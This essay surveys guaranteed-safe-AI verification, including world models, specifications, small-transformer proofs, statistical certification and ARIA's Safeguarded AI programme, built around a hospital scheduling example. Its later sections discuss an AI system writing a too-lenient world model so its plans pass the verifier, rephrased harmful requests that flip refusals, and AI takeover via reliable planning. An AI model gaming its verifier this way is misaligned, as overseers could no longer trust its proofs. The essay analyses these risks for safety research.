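A closed-loop proof needs a model of the plant, a specification and a verifier. Guaranteed safe AI has the same three parts, but its "world model" covers everything relevant that the AI system might affect, including people. Reluplex could only prove relations between a network's inputs and outputs, while a verifier with a world model can also check the effects of those outputs.

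Suppose a hospital asks a general-purpose AI system for the cheapest delivery schedule for a medicine. In the world model, each delivery tops the stock up to 300 boxes, and patients use between 80 and 120 boxes a day. The specification is that the stock never falls below 50 boxes. The verifier is a program that computes the lowest stock a schedule could lead to.

The AI system first proposes a delivery every third day. Patients could use 360 boxes in three days, so the verifier rejects the schedule and returns a counterexample, three days of 120 boxes each. The system then proposes a delivery every second day. The stock can't fall below 300 − 240 = 60 boxes, and each delivery brings it back to 300, so the specification holds as long as the world model is right.

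The verifier checked only the schedule, so the proof would be just as short if the AI system that produced the schedule had a trillion parameters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows proofs about the AI system itself, but checking the system's output is often much easier. Checking the output works only if the system can't act until the verifier has approved its plan.

The world model gives a range for how much medicine patients will use, and the verifier has to cover every possibility in that range. The researchers recommend modelling human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. The range can't be too wide, though, because no schedule would pass if the model allowed any demand at all.

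A monitor should also check the world model while the plan is running. If patients use 130 boxes in one day, which the model had ruled out, a backup such as an emergency order should take over. This is the Simplex method from control engineering, except that the monitor checks the model's assumptions as well as the machine.

A guarantee doesn't have to be a full proof. The researchers rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. They count levels 8 and above as strong. At level 8, a testing program can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and an ordinary formal proof meets this requirement by showing that the probability is zero in the model.

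### Is any model of the world good enough?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world where the dangers are. For example, nobody has a model of the human body that could predict whether an arbitrary new molecule is harmful. Even with such a model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use it. Dickson also doubted that AI would provide adequate models in time.

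The same objection applies to the hospital's model. It does not include other hospitals, so the verifier would approve a schedule that leaves them without medicine. The model also does not account for boxes that pass their expiry date.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the specification holds in the real world with a probability of at least

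$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If demand leaves the assumed range on at most one day in a thousand, for example, the hospital's guarantee is 97% for a month but 69% for a year. This guarantee includes the risk that the assumption fails, which an unconditional proof omits, but someone has to estimate ε. Estimates based on past records may be too low, because a system that searches for the cheapest plan tends to find plans whose savings depend on something the model leaves out.

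A second reply is that an AI system could take over the world only by making complicated plans that work reliably. The researchers argue that if such a system is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This doesn't fully answer Dickson, because the system's knowledge might exist only as billions of weights that nobody can interpret, and a hospital or regulator needs a model that people can inspect. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

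Proponents of safety proofs are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. A company that tests a chatbot, for example, assumes that its tests resemble real use. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

The best reply is to choose narrower problems. The researchers suggest a computer that nobody can log in to without the right password, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. None of these requires a detailed model of society. A DNA synthesiser can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, but this gives no protection against new ones. By contrast, one of the paper's eight examples is a "climate agent" whose geoengineering plans would verifiably stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. That would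 require a far more trustworthy model of the climate and living things than anyone has.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier needs a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

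Engineers can substitute something measurable for what people want, but a powerful system may satisfy the measure and defeat its purpose. They can also try to infer from people's behaviour what they want, but behaviour often fits several explanations. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or be afraid of lifts, and watching them for longer won't settle which. The paper notes that for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount would not resolve this ambiguity.

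The researchers offer several partial solutions. A specification can combine logic with a trained network, as in "never move within a metre of a person", where the network decides what counts as a person. The proof is then only as reliable as the network's recognition of people. Engineers can also demand more than safety requires, for example that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world, though such a system may not be very useful.

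They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. Once the hospital's stock can't fall below 50 boxes, the system gains nothing from extra stock. If the hospital had asked for as much stock as possible, the system would always have a reason to acquire more.

Finally, they point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. But proofs depend on it more heavily, since a person can recognise bad advice without a definition of harm.

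### What has anyone proved about a language model?

Checking a plan avoids the problem of network size, but a chatbot's answers are rarely plans that a verifier can check. Researchers would have to analyse the network itself to guarantee how a chatbot will behave in every conversation.

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved how accurate some small transformers were. Each network had one layer and fewer than 10,000 parameters, and its task was to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying all of them.

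The researchers found shorter, "compact" proofs by working out how the network does its task. The network gives more weight to larger numbers, so its success depends mainly on the largest number, the closest competitor and the number in the last position. A proof based on only these three numbers has at most 64³ cases, or about 262,000. It guaranteed an accuracy of about 98%, while the true accuracy was above 99.9%. Even shorter proofs guaranteed only about 83%.

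Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 networks. In general, the better they understood a network, the shorter and tighter the proof they could write. But each part of a network contained small irregularities that their explanation didn't cover, and the proof had to assume the worst about all of them at once. Real language models have more layers, where such errors could build up, and many more possible inputs. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ different texts of only four tokens.

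Later that year Wilson Wu, Gross and colleagues wrote similar proofs about small networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group. The proofs took 30% as long as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Other researchers have applied verification methods to real language models, but to check a much narrower property. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and GPT-2, which has 124 million. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers. The paper aims to prove that the label, or GPT-2's most likely next token, stays the same when those numbers change slightly. This is local robustness again, and the method uses zonotopes, as AI2 did for images in 2018.

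For changes of up to 0.002, the method verified GPT-2's next token for 54% of 50 texts, but its safety margin was too small and some of its answers were wrong. With a larger margin, the success rate fell to 40%, and no errors appeared in 150 checks on GPT-2 or 300 on BERT-tiny. A sound verifier would not need its margin adjusted in this way. The 150 checks also used the same 50 texts at three sizes of change, and finding no errors in 50 texts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. These results are therefore closer to well-tested estimates than to proofs.

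The property also has little to do with what people want from a chatbot. Replacing one word usually changes the numbers by far more than 0.002, so the result doesn't cover even that. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also verifies language models with zonotopes, using CORA, and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

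As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that a general-purpose language model is honest or harmless, even approximately.

### Estimating the risk instead

Statistical certification handles large networks much more easily because it needs only a model's outputs. In Levy and Perl's proposed scheme, regulators set the acceptable failure rate and engineers estimate the actual one, which separates a political decision from a technical measurement. On the ACAS Xu networks, the estimate took less than 16 minutes, while an exact count of failures took hours.

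To judge a whole category of inputs, their method averages the results for many randomly chosen examples. A standard inequality limits how far this average may be from the truth. To be 95% sure that the error is at most t, engineers need about

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}$$

examples. For an error of one percentage point, that is about 18,400. For an error of one in a million, it is about 1.8 trillion, so the method suits moderate risks better than tiny ones.

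A bigger problem for chatbots is that the method deliberately covers only random faults, and people who want a chatbot to do something harmful don't choose their words at random. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Even if the average failure rate is low, a user who can try many versions will probably find one that works.

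### Replacing the network with verified software

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a way to avoid analyzing large networks. A powerful AI system would write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification. People would then use the program without including the AI system in the finished product.

For example, if an AI system replaces the absolute-value network from earlier sections with the instruction "if x is negative, return −x, otherwise return x", it becomes trivial to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. The designers of the ACAS Xu networks in effect did the opposite when they replaced a readable table with networks to save memory.

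Nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the program, because checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may be extremely hard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that people can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. But the program still runs on physical hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting memory chips, for instance by reading one row so often that bits in the next row change. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs for the hardware too, starting with sensors and memory and building up to whole machines.

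The proposal is less convincing for tasks that people give to neural networks because they don't know how to program them. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues built a tool that turned small trained networks into readable programs, and it succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Nobody has a comparable program for recognising a cat or holding a conversation, and a short one may not exist. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays it well. It may therefore be easier to model the world and check an AI system's actions than to turn the system into a program that people can verify.

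AI-written proofs have become practical for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods firm, and the team included Gross and Agrawal, who had written compact proofs about transformers two years earlier. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that the libraries came from a Google project that tests widely used software.

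The processor runs compiled code, so a proof about that code doesn't depend on the compiler. The proofs cover particular security properties, not everything the libraries are supposed to do. They are strong evidence that AI can write proofs on a large scale, but they don't show that verified programs can replace neural networks, because people had already written these libraries as ordinary code.

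### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse had led the drafting of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use these tools. Other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper" to real problems. The archived funding calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list these as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Like the verifier in the hospital example, a gatekeeper lets an AI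 system's output through only if it meets the specification. ARIA also hoped to persuade people that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase were due. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for.

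ARIA then dropped the second round of projects on physical systems. The programme was based on the assumption that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, and ARIA says that recent progress has proved this wrong. A gatekeeper doesn't protect anyone from a model that people can use without it. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, had replaced Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from that month, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

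The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It still develops mathematical tools, whose budget has grown by £18 million, and it pays teams to use AI to help produce proofs about important software and hardware. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) discusses whether such methods could support an effort as large as the one to fix the year 2000 bug. By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight of these proof projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. Teams can apply at any time and work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks what they build. Decisions on the autumn applications were due on 30 November 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

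Some of the older goals remain. One team is working on pharmaceutical supply chains, a problem much like the hospital's. It has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients, and it is still developing its system with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists theoretical work that continues research by control engineers and verification researchers, including work on certificates for systems that behave partly at random. Ammann calls Lyapunov functions the "canonical example" of the certificates the programme wants.

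ARIA cancelled the machine learning part before anyone had built the planned system, so its retreat is little evidence of whether gatekeepers would work. It does show a practical weakness in the proposal. A gatekeeper takes years to develop and needs a separate world model for each use, while companies keep releasing general-purpose models that need neither. ARIA's move to cybersecurity has brought it closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea, but it now aims to protect other systems from attackers who use AI rather than to make AI systems safe.

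### Cheap proofs and wrong theorems

Writing proofs used to be the most laborious part of formal verification. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has only about 8,700 lines of code, but experts needed years to specify it and prove it correct. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow and Gasarch reported in October, came with a machine-checked proof. Proofs about ordinary software had also become much easier to produce. This removes a serious obstacle for guaranteed safe AI, whose verifier needs a proof for every new plan or program.

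A safety proof still needs a correct specification and world model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call these the new bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need experts, but they give good examples. In one, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", and asked it to write the step in a formal language. The right answer is 45. The system added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

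AI systems often write formal statements that are well formed but don't mean what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI system translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The proof software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another study, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software that were nearly all grammatically correct but scored only about 46% on matching what the software did. One model, asked to describe a program, essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known research paper.

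The same thing could happen to the hospital if the AI system writes the world model as well as the schedule. Suppose it puts the highest daily demand at 80 boxes instead of 120. In that model, a delivery every third day leaves at least 60 boxes, so the verifier approves the schedule. The proof is correct for that model, but the hospital may still run out of medicine. This could happen without the system intending it. If training rewards the system for plans that pass, it also rewards writing models that make passing easier.

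To catch such errors, the hospital can compare the model with its records, and software engineers can run a program and its formal model on the same random inputs to see whether they agree. Neither method is a proof. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

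Ammann expects people to spend more of their time checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is paying for software that would show them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable. In the hospital's case, people would have to decide whether 50 boxes are enough and whether the model should include the other hospitals.
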